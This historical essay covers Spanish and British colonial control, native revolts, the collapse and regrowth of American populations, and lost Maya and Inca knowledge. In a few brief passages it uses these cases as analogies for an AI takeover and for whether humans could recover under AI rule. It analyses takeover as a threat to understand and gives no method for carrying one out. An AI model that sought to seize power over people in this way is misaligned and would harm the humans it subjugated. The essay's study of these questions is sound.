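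The main institution linking the lords to the Spaniards was the encomienda, a grant of the tribute and labour that a native community owed. The holder was usually one of the conquerors, who might have gone home without such a reward. In return, he had to stay armed against revolts and help the friars convert people. The crown forbade him to live in the community. The lord collected the tribute, much as he had before the conquest, and handed over the Spaniard's share. García Martínez thinks that for lords who had previously paid the Aztecs, this was little more than a change of master.

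The friars were spread even more thinly than the conquerors, with only about 800 in Mexico in 1559. They drew their parishes to match the borders of the old native states, relied on the lords' goodwill, and took charge of educating the lords' sons. Many learned native languages well, so they knew far more about village life than other Spaniards. On later frontiers, from northern Mexico to Paraguay, missionaries gathered scattered people into new villages and often ran them with hardly any other Spaniards nearby.

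Tlaxcala did better than most. The crown promised never to grant it to a private Spaniard, and its nobles governed through their own council. In 1591 some 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on the dangerous northern frontier in return for noble status and the right to ride horses and carry arms. But Tlaxcala was still subject to the crown, which was far from what its leaders had fought for. It owed the crown maize every year and had to supply labourers to build the Spanish city of Puebla.

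The political scientist John Gerring doubts that Spain ruled indirectly at all. He argues that the conquest and the loss of population were so devastating that no native institutions remained to rule through. García Martínez is more convincing on sixteenth-century Mexico, where the same families kept collecting tribute, judging disputes and appointing officers within the same boundaries. Gerring's description fits the Caribbean islands much better.

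### How the crown tightened its hold

The Spanish crown did not want its conquerors to become a hereditary nobility in the Americas. In 1542 it issued the New Laws, which would have ended encomiendas as their holders died. The holders in Peru rebelled under Pizarro's brother Gonzalo, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The rebels ruled Peru until the crown defeated them in 1548, but by then it had given up the ban on inheriting encomiendas.

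The crown then moved more carefully, building up a bureaucracy. *Government, Colonial, in Spanish America* dates the basic framework to about 1570. The framework included district officers called corregidores, some of whom supervised the native towns. Those towns acquired elected councils, which let men from outside the old ruling families hold office. The crown also put the lords' personal dependants on the tribute rolls and made the lords salaried officials. Earlier in the century, a lord could resist a new demand by threatening to leave and take all his people with him. By 1600, few could have carried out that threat.

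Most towns also broke up into smaller ones, until there were more than 5,000. Each dealt with the government separately, and the system discouraged links between them, which made a general revolt harder to organize. The breakup also left thousands of communities that distributed their own land, tried minor cases and chose their own officers. According to García Martínez, every town that survived the epidemics kept its legal identity to the end of Spanish rule, and Mexico's present-day municipalities descend from these towns.

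### What officials could not see

The most intrusive Spanish institution was the forced labour draft. In the 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, adapted an Inca system, the mita. He moved more than a million people into new towns, where officials could count them, and ordered a large belt of highland provinces to send about a seventh of their adult men, more than 13,000, to the silver mines and mills of Potosí each year. Mexico had a similar draft for farms, mines and public works.

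Even here, the state needed native lords to choose the men, deliver them and answer for any who were missing. Men could escape the draft by moving to another community, where they counted as outsiders, and many did. A census in the 1680s found that nearly half of the native men in much of the region were living outside their home communities. Many lords kept their people at home and sent silver to hire substitutes. The mines kept operating, but the orderly society Toledo had designed largely broke down.

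The historians Karen Spalding and Steve Stern have studied how Andean lords handled this position. Southern Affairs' *Survival and Subjugation in Colonial Latin America* (2018), which compares their books, reports that lords did best when they kept delivering tribute and kept Europeans out of their communities' internal affairs. Stern thinks Andeans were nonetheless a defeated people by 1640. Spalding covers a longer period and connects a religious movement against the Spaniards in the 1560s to the great revolt of 1780, which makes the defeat look less final.

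Villagers did not always benefit from what officials could not see. In the 1560s a royal inspector, Jerónimo de Valderrama, concluded that Mexican lords, friars and encomienda holders were jointly hiding information that would have let the crown raise its tribute. They wanted to keep the villagers' labour for their own uses, such as building churches. Local elites could therefore control villagers very tightly even where royal control was loose.

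### The British in India

The British in India ruled far more people with proportionately far fewer of their own. *Britain in India, 1858–1947* (Knight, 2012) gives figures for the decades after the crown took over from the East India Company, the trading company that had conquered much of the country. The Indian Civil Service, which held nearly all the senior posts, had about 900 men. The census published in 1872 counted 241 million people, of whom 186 million lived in provinces under direct British rule, or about 200,000 for each member of the service. Between 60,000 and 70,000 British soldiers supported these officials, about one for every 3,700 Indians.

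These ratios did not change much. Ewing's *Administering India* reports that the service never had more than 1,200 members. According to Open's *The colonial core of the steel frame*, 168,000 Britons lived in India in 1931, of whom 4,000 worked in civil government and 60,000 in the army and police. India then had about 350 million people.

Indians filled the gap. Knight counts 13,000 middling civil servants, around half of them European or of mixed descent, and ten times as many Indians in the lowest jobs. Another 54 million people lived in several hundred states under Indian princes. A British agent, the resident, advised each important prince and watched his treasury. He also controlled the state's dealings with its neighbours, to make it hard for princes to act together. According to García Martínez, the princes could never get rid of a resident, but they bribed some, discredited others,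 and had considerable success in hiding the true state of their finances.

The British surveyed all of India, classified its castes and languages, and by 1901 had a paper slip for every person in the census. But a census can count the people in a village without recording who runs it. Drawing on a study of one southern district, Knight says that British power would have been "magnificently helpless" without the knowledge and authority of Indian collaborators, and that the government knew little of what happened in the villages.

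Some of India's British rulers doubted their own strength. Charles Metcalfe, acting governor-general in 1835, thought the British hold precarious because it rested on an impression of strength. His predecessor, William Bentinck, thought British power irresistible but worried about the Company's huge army of Indian soldiers. In 1857 that army rebelled, and British rule collapsed across much of northern India. The National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?* says that the force in Bengal had 135,000 Indians and 24,000 Europeans, and that mutiny affected all ten of its light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 native infantry regiments.

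The Company recovered because other Indians fought for it. Its armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas helped put down the revolt. Some of them feared a return to the rule of the Mughals, the dynasty that had dominated India before the British. The rebels also wanted different things. Many soldiers hoped to restore the Mughal emperor, while people in Oudh and Jhansi wanted their own rulers back. Afterwards, the British government greatly increased the number of British soldiers and promised to leave the remaining princes in place.

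That promise reversed a policy of tightening control. García Martínez cites estimates that 37% of the subcontinent's people lived under indirect rule in 1841 but only 22% in 1857, because the Company had annexed one state after another. The annexation of Oudh in 1856 angered people in the region where the Bengal army recruited many of its soldiers. Around 1820, Sir John Malcolm, a senior Company official, had warned that direct rule over all of India would last about fifty years. He thought an empire that kept the princes as its instruments could last as long as Britain's naval superiority. On this view, loose control could strengthen the empire, because it gave powerful Indians a reason to keep it going.

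### Where conquest stopped

Indirect rule depends on having local rulers to govern through, so conquest could take generations or fail where the Spaniards found no established state, or found one they could not reach.

Manco Inca's state at Vilcabamba lasted until 1572. Spanish officials tried to end it by negotiation. They persuaded one of Manco's sons to leave in exchange for estates, and in 1566 they made a treaty with another, who let missionaries in. Toledo then sent an army, which pursued the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, into the forest and brought him back to Cuzco. Toledo had him beheaded there.

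The last independent Maya kingdom, that of the Itza, held out much longer. Its capital was on an island in a lake in what is now northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through it in 1525, but Spaniards did not take it until March 1697, when they built a warship beside the lake and stormed the island. By then Spain had ruled Mexico City for 175 years.

In New Mexico the Spaniards lost a province they had settled in 1598. They had taken tribute and labour from the Pueblo peoples and suppressed their religious ceremonies. In August 1680 more than two dozen villages, speaking several unrelated languages, rose almost simultaneously. Runners had carried knotted cords between them to count down the days. The rebels killed about 400 colonists, including 21 friars, and drove the rest out of the province. Once the Spaniards had gone, the alliance broke up. A new governor, Diego de Vargas, met little resistance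 when he marched back in 1692, though he had to fight for Santa Fe the following year and put down another rising in 1696. Spain did not reintroduce the encomienda there, and the friars interfered less than before. The Hopi, the westernmost of the Pueblo peoples, never came back under Spanish rule.

The Mapuche of southern Chile did better still. They had no central government, so no single surrender could bind them all. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and within a few years they had destroyed or emptied all seven Spanish towns south of the Biobío river. A treaty of 1641 recognized the river as the frontier. Fighting occasionally resumed, but Spanish governors met Mapuche leaders at large assemblies to renew the peace. The Mapuche were still independent in 1860, half a century after Chile began to break away from Spain. Chile conquered them over the next two decades.

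On the plains east of New Mexico, Spain was sometimes the weaker party. The Comanches had taken up horses, which Europeans had brought to the continent, and by the middle of the eighteenth century they dominated a huge area, much of which Spanish maps showed as part of the empire. They pushed out the Apaches, raided Spanish settlements for horses and captives, and traded with the same settlements when it suited them. In 1785 and 1786 Spanish officials in Texas and New Mexico made peace with the Comanches, and kept the peace partly by giving them regular presents.

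### The revolt of Túpac Amaru

The worst threat to Spanish rule in Peru came from a native lord who helped administer it. José Gabriel Condorcanqui was responsible for collecting tribute south of Cuzco and sending men to Potosí. He claimed descent from the Inca whom Toledo had executed and took the name Túpac Amaru II. By the 1770s the crown was raising sales taxes and setting up new customs posts, while corregidores forced villagers to buy mules, cloth and other goods at inflated prices. In November 1780 Condorcanqui seized his local corregidor and had him hanged.

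García Martínez cites the sociologist Michael Hechter and colleagues, who argue that people governed by their own leaders have little reason to demand independence unless the central government suddenly asks more of them. This seems to fit the case here. Spain had asked for more, and within weeks tens of thousands of people had joined the revolt.

In January 1781 Túpac Amaru besieged Cuzco with perhaps 40,000 followers and failed to take it. Many of the defenders were native troops under Mateo Pumacahua, the lord of nearby Chinchero, who, like Túpac Amaru, claimed noble Inca blood. Most of Cuzco's old Inca nobility also sided with the Crown. The Spaniards captured Túpac Amaru in April and executed him in May, but his cousin Diego Cristóbal carried on the war, and another leader, Túpac Katari, besieged La Paz for months. Anna's *Review of The Tupac Amaru Rebellion* describes how the historian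 Charles Walker follows the fighting to 1783. Túpac Amaru had wanted the support of people of every origin, but his successors' followers increasingly attacked creoles and people of mixed descent, who might otherwise have been allies. Walker repeats an estimate that 100,000 people died.

The revolt is mixed evidence of Spanish control. Officials did not expect it, although Peru had had scores of smaller revolts since the 1730s, and they lost most of the countryside south of Cuzco for several weeks. But the rebels never won over enough of the native elite. Spain then abolished the forced sales, replaced the corregidores and began to strip the hereditary lords of their power, which weakened the class it had relied on. Pumacahua rose to high office, but in 1814, in his seventies, he joined a rebellion in Cuzco himself, and the Spaniards executed him the following year.

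### Does conquered territory pay for its own control?

If holding a conquered people takes more resources than they yield, conquest should exhaust the conqueror. A participant in the online discussion of Kokotajlo's talk thought this was roughly what happened, at least for the first generation. The conqueror has to leave soldiers behind and can't easily use the conquered as soldiers.

Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had done that, and had used native troops against the Aztecs' neighbours as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs. A second commenter pointed out that the Spaniards had left local power structures alone at first and taken over existing systems of tribute and labour. The sceptic replied that such control must be clumsy, because a ruler who doesn't know the language or the informal workings of a place will waste much of what it produces, and added that states tend to spend whatever they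 collect anyway. Kokotajlo replied that empires would hardly exist if ruling territory usually lost money. Another participant added that Spain drew so much silver from the Americas within a few decades that prices rose across Europe.

The argument from the existence of empires is weaker than it looks, though Kokotajlo is right about Mexico and Peru. Rulers tend to keep profitable places and leave the others alone, so the territories inside an empire are a biased sample. Spain's southern frontier in Chile was unprofitable. From about 1600 the crown had to send money from Peru every year to maintain a standing army there, and after 1641 it mostly stopped trying to advance. García Martínez adds that small European forces were effective only when they stayed together, and that threatening an attack cost far less than attacking and achieved much of the same result. Conquest was profitable where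 native lords already knew how to collect tribute and were willing to keep doing it, because they bore most of the cost of control.

### Was it a conquest at all?

One commenter went much further in response to *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up post in which Kokotajlo recorded some guesses before reading more history. The commenter denied that the Europeans had conquered so much. In this account, Cortés and Pizarro destroyed two new and unpopular empires with local help, but most people remained outside the conquerors' effective control until much later. The commenter said that conditions in the mines were horrific but that only a small fraction of the population worked there, and that Spain never had anything like the control Nazi Germany had over Poland or France.

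Kokotajlo admitted knowing little about the period after the conquests, but asked whether the Spaniards had not in effect enslaved many people, suppressed their religions and destroyed their temples. That would be bad enough for someone worried about AI. Kokotajlo also proposed dating a conquest from the point when a people no longer has a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive.

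The commenter describes Spanish rule accurately, but this isn't a reason to deny that the conquest happened. The commenter also understates the reach of the mines. Only a small share of Peruvians were in Potosí at any one time, but the draft took a seventh of the men each year in the provinces subject to it, which threatened nearly every household there. A Mexican village that ran its own affairs still had to pay tribute, attend church and accept a Spanish judge's ruling on its boundaries.

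Kokotajlo's test is the more useful one for AI because it concerns when resistance stops being possible, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. The Pueblos expelled the Spaniards in 1680, though someone in Santa Fe a year earlier might have said that they had lost their chance decades before. Kokotajlo also conceded that the conquered might not have wanted to rebel. Many did want to, but their leaders often had something to lose, and anyone planning a revolt had to expect other native people to fight on the Spanish side.

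### How long control lasted

How much control the conquerors had depends on the measure. One measure is how long the foreign power was the highest authority in an area and no independent native state remained there. A stricter measure is the longest part of that period without an armed challenge serious enough to threaten foreign rule.

| Area | Foreign supremacy | Longest period without a serious armed challenge |
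|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 1521–1821 (300 years) | 1542–1810 (268 years) |
| Southern Peru | 1572–1824 (252 years) | 1572–1780 (208 years) |
| Pueblo villages, except the Hopi | 1598–1680 and 1692–1821 (211 years in all) | 1696–1821 (125 years) |
| Mapuche land south of the Biobío | About 1550–1598 (under 50 years) | None |
| India | 1849–1947 (98 years) | 1858–1947 (89 years) |

The dates are approximate, and historians could dispute several of them. The Mexican count starts in 1542 because a large revolt in the west, the Mixtón War, had forced the viceroy to campaign in person the year before with tens of thousands of native allies. The Indian count starts in 1849, when the Company annexed the Punjab and ended the Sikh Empire, its last major rival in India. That count leaves out the largely unarmed movement that preceded independence.

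Neither Spain nor Britain ever controlled the daily lives of most of its subjects, but a system for taking their money could outlast the empire. After Peru became independent in the 1820s, its new government went on collecting a special tax from native Peruvians until 1854.

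## Population collapse and regrowth

For most of the first century of Spanish rule in the Americas, the population under it fell. Officials in Mexico and Peru repeatedly had to lower the counts on the tribute rolls and merge half-empty villages. A people cannot regain its culture or self-rule if too few of its members survive, so the other kinds of recovery depend on population recovery.

### Estimates of the loss

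Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived. A widely quoted estimate of 60.5 million people in 1492 comes from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019). The paper collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and calculated the total for every possible combination of one estimate per region. The 60.5 million figure is the median of these totals, half of which lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Europe had 70 to 88 million people at the time.

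There are too few regional estimates for the years after the epidemics to repeat this procedure. Koch and colleagues therefore took the median of several published totals for 1600, which was six million, and concluded that the population had fallen by 90%. They give a range of 87% to 92%, which is too narrow because it treats the six million as exact. Published totals for 1600 to 1700 run from 4.5 million to 14.4 million. A fall from 60.5 million to 14.4 million would be a loss of 76%.

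The starting figure is also shakier than it looks. Koch and colleagues used all the studies they found without judging their quality, so the method averages scholars' opinions and does not test them. Those opinions differ enormously:

| Region | Range of estimates for the time of contact | Where many estimates fall |
|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 60,000 to 8 million (Hispaniola alone) | 300,000 to 500,000 |
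| Mexico | Under 3 million to over 52 million | About 20 million |
| Central America | 0.8 to 13.5 million | 4.75 to 6 million |
| Inca territory | 4.1 to 43.8 million | About 20 million |
| Amazonia | 1 to 20 million | 8 to 20 million (recent work) |
| United States and Canada | 0.9 to 18 million | 2.8 to 5.7 million (recent work) |
| Rest of South America | 1.2 to 3.1 million | – |

Pre-conquest populations are hard to estimate, partly because the earliest witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) explains that colonists inflated the size of native towns to impress their sponsors in Europe. Scholars in the early twentieth century distrusted these reports and relied on colonial censuses, which counted only survivors. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, nearly fifty years after smallpox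 arrived.

Tribute records are a little older, but to convert quantities of maize or cloth into a population, historians have to guess how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and how many paid nothing. The best-known calculation of this kind put the population of central Mexico at 25.3 million. Another scholar worked through its uncertainties and found that the answer could be anything from 2.2 million to 28 million. Some of the highest estimates come from assuming a death rate and multiplying back from the survivors, so they cannot be used as evidence of how many people died.

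### Newer evidence

Archaeologists are still revising their population estimates, upward in some places and downward in others. According to Archaeology Magazine's *New Research Suggests Maya Population May Have Topped 16 Million* (2025), an aerial laser survey indicates that up to 16 million people lived in the Maya lowlands between 600 and 900, but many Maya cities had emptied by 1492. Pattison (2025) reports in *Science* that an analysis of tens of thousands of radiocarbon dates indicates that North America's population peaked around 1150 and had fallen by at least 30% by 1500. Because such regions had lost people before European contact, a low number of survivors there need not mean an equally large loss afterward.

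The largest downward revision is for the Caribbean. People in a small population are often distant cousins, so they share long stretches of DNA. Geneticists looked for such stretches in skeletons from the islands and estimated that Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together had only 10,000 to 50,000 inhabitants shortly before the Spaniards came, according to the Florida Museum of Natural History's *Ancient DNA retells story of Caribbean's first people*. Columbus had written of a million, and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas of three million. But a Spanish census of 1508 found 60,000 native people on Hispaniola alone, after sixteen years of colonization. Unless that census was badly wrong, the genetic estimate is too low, though Columbus's million still looks like an exaggeration.

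Antarctic ice provides a rough check on population loss across the hemisphere. When farmers die, forest grows back over their fields and takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Koch and colleagues calculated that about 56 million hectares of farmland went out of cultivation, an area roughly the size of France. One ice core showed a sudden dip in carbon dioxide around 1610, which some researchers attributed to this regrowth. King, Bauska and colleagues measured a new core and found a gradual decline from 1516 to 1670 instead (*Reconciling ice core CO2 and land-use change following New World-Old World contact*, 2024). They think the sudden dip comes from a few faulty readings.

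A gradual population decline fits the slow return of forest better than a sudden one. It fits best, though, if each person had used about seven hectares of land, whereas Koch and colleagues assumed one. The ice-core record is therefore evidence that a huge area of farmland was abandoned, but it doesn't establish how many people had farmed it.

The hemisphere likely lost tens of millions of people, and plausibly about three-quarters or more of its population. A 90% loss is a reasonable central guess, but it is much less certain than the published range implies.

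### Disease and conquest

The most widely accepted explanation for the collapse, and the one Barnett stressed in the dispute with Kokotajlo, is that the population lacked immunity to Old World diseases. Scholars call this the virgin soil hypothesis. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) compares it with a rival view it calls the Black Legend hypothesis, after an old name for tales of Spanish cruelty. On this view, disease was only one of several causes, and the population also fell because conquest brought killing, forced labour, displacement and famine and lowered the birth rate.

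Koch and colleagues stand between the two but closer to the first. They note that a disease often killed about 30% of a population not previously exposed to it, and that at least eight major diseases arrived. Eight successive losses of 30% would leave about 6% of the original population.

That calculation leaves out births. Suppose the eight epidemics were spread over a century and the surviving population grew by 2.8% a year, a rate that small societies in Brazil reached in the twentieth century. The population would end the century only about 9% smaller than it began. At 1% a year, it would end about 84% smaller. Epidemics on this scale could cause a lasting collapse only if something also kept the survivors from replacing the dead.

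When most of a village fell ill at once, nobody was well enough to bring in the harvest or nurse the sick, and people who might have lived died of hunger and thirst. Forced labour took men away from their wives and fields. Koch and colleagues cite the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci on the role of war and exploitation, and add that officials moved people by force. Hunger and distress also reduced births. These effects made the next epidemic deadlier.

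The idea that Native Americans were innately more vulnerable has weaker support. Collen and colleagues point out that smallpox and measles kept killing about 30% of the people they infected in Europe until vaccines came, despite centuries of exposure. European adults in the colonies were protected mainly because they had caught these diseases as children. Koch and colleagues report that nobody has shown genetic differences caused the higher death toll among Native Americans.

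The case for blaming the conquerors is strongest in the Caribbean. Smallpox outbreaks on ships tended to end before the ships could cross the Atlantic, and the first well-documented epidemic on Hispaniola began only in 1518. By then the native population had been falling for years, though other infections had already arrived. Mexico's epidemic of 1545 to 1548 also fits the virgin soil hypothesis poorly. By one estimate it killed 80% of the native population. Collen and colleagues attribute it to a strain of *Salmonella* that was already present in the Americas, so the disease may not have been imported, though its origin is uncertain.

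Other cases are strong evidence for the role of disease. Collen and colleagues mention a smallpox outbreak that killed 70% of the Haida in Alaska, far from any silver mine or encomienda. They also warn that the written sources are biased in both directions. Colonial writers had reason to play down the harm of colonial rule, while defenders of native rights may have played down disease to draw attention to atrocities.

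Epidemics would probably have killed a great many people even if the Europeans had come only to trade. But a century of decline is much harder to explain without the labour drafts, wars and removals. Conquest also kept populations down, so a conquered people's chance of recovering its numbers depended partly on what its rulers demanded. If disease had been the only cause, we could learn little about subjugation from the collapse, since peaceful visitors would have caused it too.

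### Crash and rebound in Brazil

Sixteenth-century records are too poor to show how populations changed in the years just after contact. Brazil's records are much better, because some of its peoples met outsiders only in the twentieth century. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses repeated censuses of the country's 238 surviving contacted societies, and dates contact from the start of sustained peaceful relations with missionaries, officials or other Brazilians.

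The declines were as severe as any the Spanish chroniclers described. In the 22 societies with an earlier estimate, the population before contact was on average 5.5 times the population at contact. Three-quarters of the recorded declines linked to contact exceeded 80%. In the 24 societies that officials counted at contact and again within twenty years, the population fell by a further 43% on average. Populations reached their lowest point an average of 8.6 years after contact.

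Most of the surviving societies then grew. In a statistical model fitted to the censuses, decline turns into growth after about three years, and growth levels off at 2.8% a year. Around 85% of the surviving societies had grown overall since contact, many by 3% to 4% a year, among the fastest growth ever recorded in human populations. Some of this growth came from immigration and from small groups merging. Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that the rebound was faster in later decades, when medicine was better, or among groups nearer to towns and roads, although they caution that such effects are hard to detect.

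Many societies recovered from very small populations. Among the 128 whose lowest count is known, the median low was 108 people. Three groups, the Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia, apparently recovered from fewer than ten. Others were close to disappearing when the paper came out. The Akuntsu had five members, and a man known to outsiders as Tanaru, who died in 2022, was the last of his people.

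Hamilton and colleagues simulated thousands of populations over the hundred years after contact to estimate how the risk of extinction varied with population size. Groups of two people died out in 98% of the runs, and groups of more than 500 almost never did. Better health care made the most difference to groups of about 10 to 20. Most larger groups would survive without it, and chance events, such as a run of children of the same sex, decided whether smaller groups survived.

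These results are encouraging only about the societies that survived. About 75% of the known societies in Brazil had already vanished, and the country's native population had fallen by more than 95%. A society that dropped to 40 people and died out in 1700 would not be among the 128 with a recorded low point, so the median of 108 does not show that a group of about a hundred is generally safe. The simulations avoid part of this problem because they include populations that die out. But the researchers estimated the deaths after contact from societies that had survived it, and they left out the effects of inbreeding. They also assumed that the extra deaths would stop after twenty years, so the simulations omit later deaths from causes such as losing land to ranchers.

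Groups of a few hundred people scattered around the world could probably survive a single disaster and multiply again if whatever caused it then left them alone. But the Brazilian rebound is no evidence that people could recover under an AI ruler that kept taking their land or killing them.

### How long regrowth takes

A population that has fallen tenfold takes ln(10) / ln(1 + r) years to recover, where r is the yearly growth rate. Recovery takes about 83 years at 2.8% growth, 231 years at 1%, and about 460 years at 0.5%. A difference in growth that people would hardly notice from one year to the next can therefore lengthen recovery from three generations to eighteen.

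Mexico's native population was among the slower to recover. Koch and colleagues cite a low point of 1.5 million native people in central Mexico in 1650. A count from around 1810 implies about 3.7 million native people in the whole colony. The two figures do not cover the same area, but together they suggest growth of a little over half a percent a year. At that rate, a population takes about four centuries to recover from a tenfold loss. The historians Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook favoured a very high figure for Mexico's population before the conquest. According to History Reclaimed, an opinion site that rejects their estimates, they thought Mexico did not regain that level until 1947. By then the total included millions of people of partly or wholly Spanish or African descent.

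Mexico's native population recovered slowly because epidemics returned, including a severe one in the late 1730s, and villages still owed tribute and labour. Estates also took over much of the land that earlier deaths had emptied, which left later generations less to farm. Recorded growth was slower still because many people with one native parent counted as mestizos.

Farther north, the decline lasted even longer. Koch and colleagues cite estimates of one million native people in the United States and Canada in 1800 and a low point of 490,000 as late as the 1930s, though many historians put the low point nearer to 1900. The first epidemics there had struck centuries earlier. In the meantime, the United States had fought a long series of wars against native peoples and moved many of them off their land.

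Mexico's population began to regrow under Spanish rule, so its people did not have to regain political power first. Regrowth did depend on having rulers who wanted their subjects alive, or at least had nothing to gain from their absence. The Spanish crown got part of its revenue from tribute, so it benefited from having more villagers.

### Genetic bottlenecks

Geneticists can detect a past population collapse in the DNA of living people. They do this by estimating the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one did. This number is usually several times smaller than the number of people alive. Geneticists call a sharp, temporary fall in effective population size a bottleneck.

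*Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* (Castro e Silva, Ferraz and colleagues, 2021) estimated how this number changed over the last twenty generations for seven groups of native peoples in South America and Mexico. It fell by 90% on average. The decline was 59% on the Pacific coast of Peru, 96% among Quechua speakers and more than 99% in two of the three Mexican groups. The average matches Koch's 90%, which came from entirely different evidence.

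The agreement is partly luck, because effective size does not track headcounts closely. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* (Garcia, Arslanian and colleagues, 2023) found that the effective size of a southern Mexican population fell from about 94,000 a thousand years ago to 4,800 two hundred years ago. Yet the number of native people in Mexico had been rising for well over a century by then. The small sample of 33 people may explain some of the mismatch. Effective size can also stay low when a growing population lives in isolated villages and people marry their neighbours.

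A larger study, *The evolutionary history and unique genetic diversity of Indigenous Americans* (Castro e Silva, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), sequenced 128 genomes from 45 peoples in eight countries and points to the same kind of isolation. It found a population bottleneck after contact in nearly all regions, strongest in northern Mexico, and recent recovery in western South America and the Chaco, a dry lowland east of the Andes. Many people had long stretches of DNA in which the copies from both parents were identical, as happens when parents are related. The researchers link this to communities that colonization had shrunk and cut off from one another.

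A population that regrows does not recover the genetic variety it lost. Live Science's *DNA study of nearly 200 Indigenous genomes reveals unknown Asian 'ghost' population* reports that Tábita Hünemeier, one of the study's leaders, said today's diversity is only a fraction of what existed before Europeans came. In some regions, however, she and her colleagues found genetic continuity of more than 9,000 years. All such studies sample the descendants of survivors, so they cannot measure the loss of peoples who left no descendants.

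### The Taíno

The Taíno of the Caribbean, the first people Columbus met, have living descendants, though historians described them as extinct for centuries. Their villages had disappeared from Spanish records by the later sixteenth century, but many people in the islands kept family traditions of Taíno ancestry, which geneticists have confirmed. Zimmer (2020), in The New York Times, reports that Taíno ancestry averages about 14% in Puerto Rico, 6% in the Dominican Republic and 4% in Cuba. Collen and colleagues cite an estimate that the native population from which today's Puerto Ricans descend shrank to an effective size below 100.

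Millions of people therefore have Taíno ancestors, and some now identify as Taíno and have formed organizations. It is hard to call this a demographic recovery of the Taíno as a people, because their descendants survived by becoming part of a new Spanish-speaking population of mostly European and African origin. The geneticist David Reich, who led the DNA study of the islands, called what happened "a systematic program of cultural erasure" and said that the lower population estimate made it no less significant.

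Something similar happened across much of Brazil, where people of mostly non-native descent have on average 13.4% native ancestry (Tavares, Missaggia and colleagues, 2026, *Genetic insights into the peoples who shaped the American continent*). The mixing was brutal, and about 35% of the maternal lines in Brazil are native but only 2.4% of the paternal ones, because Portuguese men had children with native women while few native men left lasting male lines.

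Conquerors and conquered in the Americas belonged to one species and had children of mixed descent. Humans could not survive an AI takeover in this way, and would have to maintain their own population under AI rule.

### Numbers today

By official counts, Indigenous populations have grown very fast in recent decades. Much of that growth comes from people changing how they describe themselves, or from census offices changing how they ask.

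Brazil's 2022 census counted about 1.7 million Indigenous people, up from about 900,000 in 2010. That growth, more than 5% a year, is faster than births could plausibly explain. In 2022 the census office reached more communities and asked people in more places directly whether they considered themselves Indigenous. The new figure is still far below the 5 to 10 million people who Tavares and colleagues say lived in Brazil when the Portuguese arrived.

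In the United States, the number of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race, rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. The number who gave no other race rose much less, from 2.9 million to 3.7 million. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau had redesigned the question and recorded more of what people wrote in. In Mexico, about 23 million people called themselves Indigenous in 2020, roughly three times as many as spoke an Indigenous language.

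A United Nations commission put the Indigenous population of Latin America at about 58 million in 2018. Adding Canada's 1.8 million and the broad count for the United States gives nearly 70 million for the Americas, slightly more than Koch and colleagues' estimate for 1492. Indigenous people are now around one in fifteen of the hemisphere's roughly one billion people.

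## What happened to languages, religions and knowledge

Far fewer people in the Americas speak an Indigenous language than count as Indigenous. A population can regrow from a few survivors because children inherit their ancestry, but someone has to teach them a language, a ritual or a craft. Any of these can be lost if one generation doesn't learn it, and specialized knowledge is most at risk. Many peoples in Brazil fell to about a hundred members. In a group that small, one old man may be the only person who knows a ceremony, and if he dies before teaching it, the ceremony is lost even if the population later grows.

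Whether a lost language, religion or body of knowledge can be recovered depends on what survives of it. People who give up a practice under threat can resume it when the threat ends, if some of them are still alive. If the last practitioners have died, their descendants may be able to relearn it from records. Without records, they can only invent something new to replace it.

### The burned Maya books

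The Maya wrote on bark paper as well as stone. According to The Conversation's *Grolier Codex ruled genuine*, sixteenth-century Spaniards described Maya books of history, prophecy, songs, genealogy and astronomy.

Diego de Landa, a Franciscan friar who spoke fluent Yucatec Maya, was the most notorious destroyer of these books. In 1562 he learned that baptized Maya in Yucatán were still worshipping their old gods, and he believed he had found evidence of human sacrifice. UNC Libraries' *Diego de Landa (1524–1579)* describes the inquisition he held at Maní, where the friars tortured Maya suspects and burned their books. EBSCO's *Maya books (destruction of)* (2023) puts the number of books at 27, and NOVA's *Time Line of Decipherment* at hundreds if not thousands. Even if the lower figure is right for Maní, other books were burned or decayed elsewhere.

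Only four Maya books from before the conquest are known. Three are in Dresden, Paris and Madrid. The fourth, the Grolier Codex, turned up in Mexico in 1965, and most scholars now accept it as genuine. All four consist of tables and almanacs, so the histories and songs that the Spaniards mentioned are missing. Some of this material survived because Maya nobles learned the Latin alphabet from the friars and used it to write down their traditions. The best known of these texts is the *Popol Vuh*, a K'iche' Maya account of the creation of the world and the K'iche' ruling families.

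By the nineteenth century nobody could read the Maya script, but Landa had left a description of Yucatán that matched some of its signs to Spanish letters. In 1952 the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov argued that these signs stood for syllables. Scholars built on his idea, using living Maya languages to work out which words the syllables spelled, and can now read most of the inscriptions on stone. The Maya regained a good part of their written history after several centuries, but decipherment cannot recover the texts that Landa burned.

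### Knotted cords that nobody can fully read

The Incas had no script of this kind and kept their records on khipus, sets of knotted and coloured cords. Spanish witnesses said that khipus recorded events, accounts, biographies and poetry. The anthropologist Sabine Hyland explains in an article reposted as Tea at Trianon's *Inca String Codes* (2025) that researchers can read the numbers on most khipus but not what the numbers refer to. They may know that a cord records 143 of something without knowing whether it was llamas, soldiers or days of work.

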